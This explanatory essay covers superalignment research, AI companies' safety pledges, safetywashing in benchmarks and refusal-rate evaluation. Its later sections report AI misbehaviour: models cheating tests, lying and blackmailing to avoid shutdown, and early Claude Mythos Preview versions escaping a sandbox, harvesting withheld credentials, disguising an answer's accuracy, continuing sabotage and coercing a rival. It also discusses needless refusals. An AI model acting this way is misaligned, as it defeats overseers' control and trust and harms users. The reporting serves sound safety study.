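| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest teacher, up from about 25% |
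| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student | Clear gains from teaching through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | A further 10 to 20 points |

The gain on language questions came from rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With this change, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5, although its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2. But the change did not help on every data set, and no method worked in all three settings.

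The results were worst for predicting people's preferences, which is what the reward model does in RLHF and is therefore the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

They also explained why even these results might be too optimistic. A superhuman model trained on a great deal of human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it may learn to give the answer its supervisor expects, errors included. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small ones. Their training text probably also included questions like the test items, with human answers, whereas no text contains superhuman knowledge. To check this second problem, the researchers ran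 a small test with an image model whose original training used no labels, and it still clearly outperformed its supervisor.

Imitation was already a problem in the preference task. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but the researchers could find the peak only by looking at the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, reaches a similar conclusion. It derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on how good the teacher is and on the training objective. The teacher must be fairly accurate, its confidence must match how often it is right, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

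The experiment is real work on the control problem, but it covers only part of it. It tests whether a student can answer better than its teacher, and none of the students had an incentive to withhold correct answers. Measuring PGR also requires correct answers, which people will not have for the tasks where they most need the method. Burns and colleagues warned in the introduction that their set-up differed in important ways from the real problem, and they described those differences in later sections.

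### What happened to the team and its compute

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. In November 2023, Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work, and he formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into broader research.

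Four days after Leike's resignation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Most of them thought the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. All six spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

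Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn understood their plan as a shift from theoretical work on how to make future models safe towards testing models in development. The passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%.

In a later investigation, the New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to the business newsletter Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Almost any technical work could count as "safety-adjacent", so nobody could hold the company to that phrase.

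The 2023 pledge was more specific, but OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second reading, giving the team 1% to 2% would not yet have broken the promise by May 2024. OpenAI could also have argued that other teams' work counted towards the total. But it gave Kahn neither explanation, and the routine refusals are hard to reconcile with a plan to give the team much more compute later.

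### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a different kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The pledge did not depend on anyone solving the control problem, and it would require no sacrifice from Anthropic unless its safeguards fell behind.

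Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus about risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor, a news site, reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

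Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the automatic pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to competitors. Outsiders may learn more about the company's risks than they did under the old policy, but publishing a risk report does not oblige the company to pause.

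Anthropic's argument has some merit, because the world may well be less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But the same argument would justify almost anything a competitor might do first. A commenter on an essay by Leike compared AI companies' position to a case devised by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George, an unemployed chemist who objects to weapons research, is offered a job doing it. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. The commenter concluded that companies "cannot help but race ahead and take shortcuts".

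On a critical reading, Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, which was the reason the pledge had been valuable. Pausing puts a company at a disadvantage mainly because its competitors continue, so a pledge that the company can drop because of competition would rarely bind it when it mattered. Semafor quotes a board member who said the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Homer's Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to be released when he hears the sirens.

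### Broken, revised or made for reputation

A company breaks a promise if the terms are clear enough to apply, the promise has come due, and the company has not kept it. It revises its judgment if it openly withdraws a commitment because it has learned something that changes the case for it. It makes a promise for the sake of its reputation if it never expected to keep it, or worded it so that keeping it would require little. Proving this takes evidence of what the company intended at the time, and later conduct is only indirect evidence of that.

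OpenAI's compute pledge looks most like a broken promise, though its vague terms make that harder to prove. The announcement was partly a recruitment notice, with the 20% figure in its opening lines, so OpenAI benefited from the pledge before spending anything. That gives critics a reason to suspect that OpenAI made it to improve its reputation. But two of the company's most senior researchers put their names to the pledge, and one of them resigned partly over the lack of compute. People inside a company can differ about how seriously to take its promises. Kahn's reporting describes what OpenAI's leaders later refused, but does not establish what they intended in July 2023.

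Anthropic's change looks more like a revised judgment, since the company announced it and gave reasons. It is less clear whether the company had learned anything new. It could not have known in 2023 that the industry would fail to agree on the risks, but it already had competitors and should have expected some of them to continue if it paused. Anyone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge has a fair complaint, even if removing a commitment is more honest than keeping one the company no longer means to honour.

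OpenAI and Anthropic described the hard problem accurately, but they overstated, or at least misjudged, what they would give up to deal with it. Neither case fits the simplest form of safetywashing, in which a company presents easy work as progress on a hard problem.

### The state of the work in 2026

Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. A year earlier he had been getting nervous, because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying to users, and most were willing to blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Simple changes to training had since reduced much of this, and Anthropic's measure of misconduct like the blackmail had been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025.

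Leike's evidence came mostly from automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He called this very imperfect but the best measure available. He thought evaluation awareness had affected the scores, but much less than real improvement had.

But he also said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced, and that how to align systems whose actions people cannot understand was "to this day" unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks where the quality of the work is a matter of judgment, and had made little progress. As he had at OpenAI, he hoped to avoid the hardest version of the problem by building a trustworthy automated researcher, whose work people could still check, and leaving the alignment of superintelligence to it.

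Anthropic has since tested parts of that plan. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, set AI agents to work on the problem Burns and colleagues had posed, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. According to an outside blogger's summary, *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, at a cost of $18,000. Two human experts had recovered 23% in seven days. The blogger wrote in the headline that Claude beats humans "4x at AI Safety Research", which turned a ratio of two scores on one well-defined problem into a claim about the whole field.

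Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and tried again. They found fixes for all ten that largely preserved the models' general abilities. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen during their search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had experimented on.

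These substantial results suggest that once people can measure a fault, AI systems can find ways to reduce it faster than human researchers. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks already measured them, and the control problem includes faults that no one knows how to measure. Supervisors may also still be able to follow a model that is 4.7 times larger. The results are good evidence for part of Leike's plan, the claim that AI can do useful alignment research, but they don't show whether people could trust that research once they can no longer check it.

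A commenter on Leike's essay explained why such trust might be misplaced. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to notice it. Such mistakes occur in small judgments, such as which results to plot or which patterns to report, and the work involves too many of these for people to check them all.

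OpenAI turned to safety cases in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety-critical industries used these structured arguments before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Applying them to training makes sense because a capable system could do harm before its release. A safety case is also easier to challenge than a pledge, because critics can attack each step of the argument. But it still needs evidence. A safety case for a system more capable than its supervisors would have to show that the system was not just pretending to behave well in tests, and the experiments described above do not establish that.

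Senior people at both companies still say openly that the problem is unsolved. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

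Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his personal view in a November interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expected better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. As Patel summarizes it, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while rapidly becoming more capable.

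## Safety benchmarks: scores that rise with general capability

Chen and colleagues relied on public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items whose scores developers report as measures of a safety property, such as honesty or resistance to jailbreaks. Some of these scores rise whenever models get better at answering questions of any kind, so a company can use them to present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any separate safety work.

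In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tried to measure how common this is. The idea came from Dan Hendrycks, who had recommended a questionnaire for researchers in the comments on Scholl's original post. The paper uses "safetywashing" more narrowly than Scholl did, to mean misrepresenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety. It concludes that around half of the benchmarks examined could be used this way.

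### How the method works

The researchers first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took 26 chat models, which developers had trained to answer users, and 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text, and analysed the two groups separately. All of them were open models that anyone could download. Each model took twelve standard capability tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. The researchers rescaled the results of each test so that the average was zero and the variance one, and then combined them:

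$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*, and *w* is the weight of that test. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible, with the squared weights adding up to one. The resulting score, called the first principal component, is a fair summary of general capability because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In this study, it accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

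If all twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small model in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

The researchers then gave the same models a safety benchmark, reversing its scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. This measure ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order of the models. When no two models tie, the formula is:

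$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models, and *d* is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table below ranks five invented models from lowest to highest.

| Model | Capability score | Rank | Truthfulness test | Rank | Jailbreaks resisted | Rank |
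|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.1 | 1 | 31% | 1 | 70% | 4 |
| B | −1.0 | 2 | 42% | 3 | 58% | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 40% | 2 | 81% | 5 |
| D | 1.4 | 4 | 55% | 4 | 66% | 3 |
| E | 2.5 | 5 | 63% | 5 | 62% | 2 |

On the truthfulness test, only B and C are out of order, by one rank each. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 1 and 9. They add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2. The capability ranking of these five models therefore predicts their order on truthfulness almost perfectly, but hardly predicts their order on jailbreak resistance at all.

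Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. To decide what counts as high, they compared the capability tests with one another and found an average correlation of 67.5%. A safety benchmark with a correlation near that average is about as closely related to capability as one capability test is to another. They treated anything below 40% as low.

### Which benchmarks track capability

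The main analysis covered about twenty safety measures for language models, and an appendix added about a dozen more. These are some of the results for chat models.

| Area | What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench: quality of answers in 80 conversations, graded by an AI model | 79% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena: which of two anonymous answers users prefer | 62% |
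| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82% |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI: harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −50% |
| Ethics | Sycophancy: repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice: avoiding common falsehoods | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY: questions about long passages of text | 89% |
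| Scalable oversight | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval: unequal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Attacks | ANLI: reasoning questions written to fool older models | 82% |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared | −31% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology: questions related to biological weapons | −88% |

The alignment results matter most for company announcements. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure response quality, and models' rankings on Chatbot Arena matched their general capability about as closely as their rankings on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that was one of the twelve capability tests. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a developer that trains a larger model will usually score higher on both alignment benchmarks.

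Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with the computing power used in training for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it. The correlation was 92% for QuALITY and 83% for TruthfulQA. If a company reported either score as a safety result, readers would mostly be learning how much computing power it had used to train the model.

Scores on some safety benchmarks fall as general capability rises, a sign that stronger models may be less safe in those respects. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. They also did somewhat worse in the MACHIAVELLI games, though scores differed little between models. A company can't improve these results simply by building a stronger model, so Ren and colleagues considered such benchmarks much harder to misuse.

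The way researchers score a test can decide which group it falls into. Calibration, for example, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Mathematically, the score is the sum of two terms:

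$$\text{Brier} = \text{mean}\big[(a-c)^2\big] + \text{mean}\big[a(1-a)\big]$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score, 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while a measure built from the first term alone had a correlation of only 20%.

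Ren and colleagues give one example of a developer misusing a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, contains questions whose text does not settle the answer, so an unbiased model should say that it can't tell. A second version, whose text does contain the answer, serves as a comparison and mainly tests reading. Its correlation with capability is 77%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. BBQ's creators had explained the second version's purpose, and Ren and colleagues concluded that such explanations do little to stop misuse.

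They described three ways capability work gets labeled as safety: a safety team or a well-known safety researcher publishes it, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher wants a grant. They did not claim that developers generally mean to deceive, and in the first case it is possible that nobody thought about the label.

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design tests where that correlation is low. They said developers should not claim improved safety unless they have improved it relative to capability, and researchers should recalculate the correlations as training methods change. They also advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve by itself.

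### Limits of the argument

A safety property can matter even when its benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. If a new model gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses because it knows more medicine, its users are safer in that respect. But the company can't cite the score as evidence that its safety team achieved something. Ren and colleagues accept that properties like truthfulness probably improve as models become more capable. They add that overall risk can still rise, because the same progress makes a model more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

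The correlations are also calculated across different models, so they can't show what a particular kind of training achieved. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the training. Ouyang and colleagues did roughly this when they found that raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Human preference ratings rise with capability across models, but capability explains little of that gap. Ren and colleagues discuss this kind of comparison and object that later researchers tend to drop such controls. That is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a company's old and new models, which usually differ in many ways at once, but it doesn't count against comparisons that keep the control.

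Another possibility is that the developers with the most money spend more on both capability and safety training. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if safety training alone raised the safety scores. The base models help to test this because they have had no training in how to treat users. Among them, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 70% with capability, and MT-Bench scores 64%. So most of the link on these two tests probably doesn't come from safety training.

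More capable models tended to be less resistant to human-written jailbreaks. The correlation between capability and resistance was −79% among base models, presumably because a more capable model is better at producing whatever text the prompt calls for. It was only −31% among chat models, so developers' training choices seem to have weakened the relationship. This is some of the best evidence in the study that safety training can have an effect separate from capability, and it would not be visible in a single company's score.

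A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random scores would have no correlation either. A test can also stop separating models because nearly all pass it, as happened with one of the moral-choice tests in the appendix. WMDP has a further weakness if a company uses it to show that a model is safe. It counts knowledge of dangerous subjects against the model, so a model that knows very little scores very well on safety.

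The choice of models also affects the figures. Eight of the 26 chat models were from the Qwen 1.5 family, so the study had fewer than 26 independent examples. Even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation stronger than 39%, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Several of the low correlations may therefore be indistinguishable from zero. The models also ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations, but customers and regulators usually compare a few leading models of similar ability. In the invented example, the correlation on truthfulness is 0.9, yet the less capable of models B and C is the more truthful.

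Most of the capability tests have one correct answer per question, and so do many of the safety tests that correlate with them. Some of the correlation may come from this shared format. When models had to write their own answers to TruthfulQA and a grader judged only whether the answers were true, the correlation fell from 81% to 33%. But a model can score well on that measure by declining to comment, and when the grader also required the answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 73%. MT-Bench consists of open conversations and still has a correlation of 79%, so format explains at most part of the correlation.

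Ren and colleagues have a weaker case when they call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Christiano defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, and neither of the main alignment benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' paper measures that. Their results show that preference tests measure alignment poorly, which most alignment theorists would readily accept. A model's raw score on GPQA is also not a result about scalable oversight. GPQA was designed for experiments on whether people can get true answers from a system that knows more than they do, and such an experiment could succeed or fail at any given score. Ren and colleagues reply that work on scalable oversight has in practice drifted towards raising scores in mathematics and question answering.

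Some of the researchers had also helped create benchmarks in the study, including MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and the collection behind the jailbreak tests. All three turned out to be hard to misuse. But Hendrycks and Basart also worked on ETHICS, which the study reports is mostly a test of capability.

### Newer models and AI agents

These figures describe open models from 2023 and the first half of 2024. The researchers left GPT-4o and other closed models out of the main analysis, partly because they could not obtain the internal probabilities that some tests require. A correlation found in one set of models can also change when developers start to train for the property. Sycophancy, for example, got worse as models became more capable in the 2024 study. But after the failed GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to test for it before each launch, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues' AI agents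 found ways to reduce it. The 2024 figure of −67% is therefore a poor guide to current models.

The twelve capability tests are also a poor guide to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to about 62% in roughly eighteen months. Over the same years, researchers kept finding agents that carried out malicious or unclear instructions far too often. In one study, when a request left out a detail that a tool needed, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking the user. Such inventions can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent that makes up an account number may send money to a stranger.

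Agents that did well on separate skills did not reliably succeed at whole tasks. GPT-4 produced travel plans that met every condition only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual conditions far more often. Similarly, an agent that obeys each safety rule in a separate test may still break one when several apply at once. The review contains little direct evidence of this, because only two of its 27 papers are mainly about safety or security. A narrative review can show that failures persist while scores rise, but measuring how closely capability and safety are correlated in agents would require the kind of calculation that Ren and colleagues made.

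*Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term differently, to mean that current evaluation methods systematically overestimate how safe models are. It describes five mechanisms that cause the overestimate and argues that published results already contain evidence of each. It distinguishes "structural decoupling", one form of the gap between benchmark safety and real behaviour, from ordinary distribution shift, in which users' requests differ from the test items. As a remedy, it proposes a Safety Washing Index, a set of criteria that outside auditors could apply to an evaluation.

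The two studies cover separate questions about a benchmark. A test could have no correlation with capability and still fail to predict how a model treats its users, while a test of medical accuracy could correlate closely with capability and predict real harm very well. Safety washing, in the ICML paper's sense, also doesn't require a misleading statement, because a company could accurately report results from tests that make the model look safer than it is. An auditor's poor rating would then be a criticism of the evaluation, and showing that the company was dishonest would take further evidence.

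### Refusal rates and single prompts

In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It added that such a claim is only as sound as the evaluations behind it. Anthropic had already warned in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many evaluations were limited as indicators of capability or safety. The later post goes further by applying that warning to the wording of safety claims.

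Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its capabilities. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a similar division, in which scores on a test of moral knowledge rose with general capability and scores on tests of behaviour did not. But they warned against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which benchmarks were correlated.

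Much of Anthropic's post concerns refusals. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and OpenAI used a similar measure when it claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to disallowed requests. Anthropic mainly objects that a refusal can itself do harm. A model that declined every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test, but someone in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would make an attack easier.

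Anthropic recommends counting needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look similar. The first refuses 99 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones, while the second refuses 95 and 3. The first has the better refusal rate on harmful requests, but it refuses 37 more harmless requests to stop four more harmful ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern nerve gas, but not if they concern mild insults. The refusal rate measures neither the needless refusals nor the severity of the harm. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance that accompanies a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic also asks researchers to treat both harm and excessive refusal as failures.

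This objection also applies to some benchmarks that Ren and colleagues considered hard to misuse. Their jailbreak tests counted the share of attacks that failed, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Such a test has little connection with general capability, but a company could still raise its score by making its model less useful.

Tests that consist of a single prompt also miss failures that appear only over several messages. People often get harmful information out of a model gradually, and Ryan quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". The newspaper Business Standard describes Anthropic's example, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be looking for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look innocent, and only the whole conversation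 shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

A model can fail in a much larger share of conversations than of single prompts, even when users aren't trying to trick it. If a model mishandled 2% of messages, and its mistakes were independent, about 18% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one mistake. A company could still accurately report a 2% failure rate for single prompts.

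Longer tests need more grading, and companies increasingly leave that to AI models. Business Standard lists several weaknesses that Anthropic found in such graders. They may give higher scores to long answers or to models from their own developer, and they may pass a harmful reply because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends that developers check these graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty, which matters for any claim that a new model is safer than the old one. If the old model passes 97% of 500 test items and the new one passes 98%, the difference is five items, which could easily be due to chance.

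Once people are using its models, a company can check whether a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI calls its tests proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. It compared how often models respected warnings in one evaluation and in actual use. Some of the models were prone to metagaming, or adapting to what they think a test measures. OpenAI had expected these models to behave better in the test, but they respected warnings more often in actual use.

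The test therefore gave the wrong rate for these models, and the error was in an unexpected direction. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in actual use. So OpenAI had some evidence that one model was safer than another for this behaviour, but it could not treat the test's figure as the rate at which either model would ignore a warning.

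## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: better aligned and more dangerous at once

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does or how often people use the model. Both matter for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as the best-aligned model it had released and also the one likely to pose the greatest risk from misalignment.

Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write programs to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic kept the model from the general public, mainly because people could misuse these skills, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Anthropic employees had used early versions since 24 February.

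Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension it could measure. Two sentences later in the same paragraph, Anthropic wrote that the model probably also carried "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

Both claims are relative. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report published under the company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, comes closest to giving an absolute level of risk. It covers the risk that the model, acting on its own inside an organization, makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and gave no number.

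### What the tests measured

Most of the evidence for the "best-aligned" claim comes from automated auditing, the method behind Leike's optimism in January. Anthropic had an investigator model run about 2,300 sessions with each model, based on about 1,150 scenarios, and a judge model scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions, such as deception, flattery and help with fraud. Mythos Preview cooperated with misuse less than half as often as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour. It refused harmless requests no more often than Opus 4.6 did.

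Anthropic and outside testers also ran narrower tests.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions while finishing a hard task in a simulated live system | 0.3% of cases | All higher |
| Following Anthropic's "constitution", its description of how Claude should behave, on 15 dimensions | Best on 8 | Level with it on the other 7 |
| Sabotaging AI safety research unprompted (outside testers, early version) | No cases | No figure given |
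| Continuing sabotage that was already under way (outside testers, two early versions) | 12%, then 7% | Opus 4.6: 3%; Sonnet 4.6: 4% |

The last row is an exception to the general improvement. In 65% of the cases where the early version continued the sabotage, its written reasoning did not match what it did, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers cautioned that they had placed the model in the middle of sabotage it might never have started itself.

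Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found another exception in a simulated vending-machine business. Andon told competing models that only the most profitable would stay in operation. An early version of Mythos Preview made a rival dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless it could dictate the rival's prices. Neither of the older Claude models in the test did anything like this. Anthropic regretted that it could not give Andon the final version.

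The phrase "essentially every dimension" therefore fits Anthropic's own tests of the final model better than it fits outsiders' tests of earlier ones. Anthropic's audit also used Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as investigators and judges. The company compared the scores the two models gave and found no sign that either favoured itself.

### The incidents

Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment tests before letting employees use the model as an agent, a step it had not taken with earlier models. The tests found no consistent misaligned goals, and the company gave employees access. The most worrying behaviour emerged only during that use. These failures tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had trouble simulating in its automated audit.

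Among the incidents that Anthropic described, all involving early versions:

- Asked to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped every similar job that anyone at the company was running, despite warnings to be careful.
- It searched the memory of running programs and found passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.
- It obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.
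- In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, and the researcher got the email while eating a sandwich in a park. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It then added training that penalized this sort of behaviour. It found no clear cover-ups by the final model, but that model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

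These events were very rare. Automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%. The alarming incidents came from early versions of the model, which were still less prone to unwanted actions than their predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. On Christiano's definition, some of these failures are arguably lapses of judgment by a system trying to do what its user wanted. The cover-ups are harder to excuse, because researchers found activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion in the model's internal computations during those episodes. This suggests that the model represented its actions as something to hide.

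### The mountain guide

Anthropic used the example of a mountain guide to explain how a better-aligned model could pose more risk. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, people give a more capable model more access and watch it less. Such a model can also do more damage when it goes wrong, and it may work in ways that users find hard to follow.

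A simple formula makes the reasoning exact:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{rate of bad actions} \times \text{harm per action} \times \text{amount of use}$$

Suppose an old model takes a bad action in 100 of every million tasks, each bad action costs $1,000 to fix, and people give the model one million tasks. The expected cost is $100,000. A new model takes a bad action in only 10 of every million tasks, but each one costs $10,000 to fix, and people give it five million tasks. It can be expected to take 50 bad actions, which cost $500,000 in total. The expected harm has risen fivefold even though the rate of bad actions has fallen tenfold. The rate would have had to fall fiftyfold to keep the expected harm at its old level.

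These figures are invented, and Anthropic published no estimate of harm per action or of how much the model's use had grown. But the risk depends on all three factors in the formula, and "best-aligned" mostly describes the first, which is what most alignment tests measure.

Anthropic also partly controls the amount of use, which it reduced by limiting the release. Inside the company, however, employees used the model "quite broadly" because it was reliable, and often gave it more access and less supervision than earlier models. Confidence in a low rate of bad actions thus raised the other two factors. An error in the measured rate would therefore do more harm, because people will already have acted on it.

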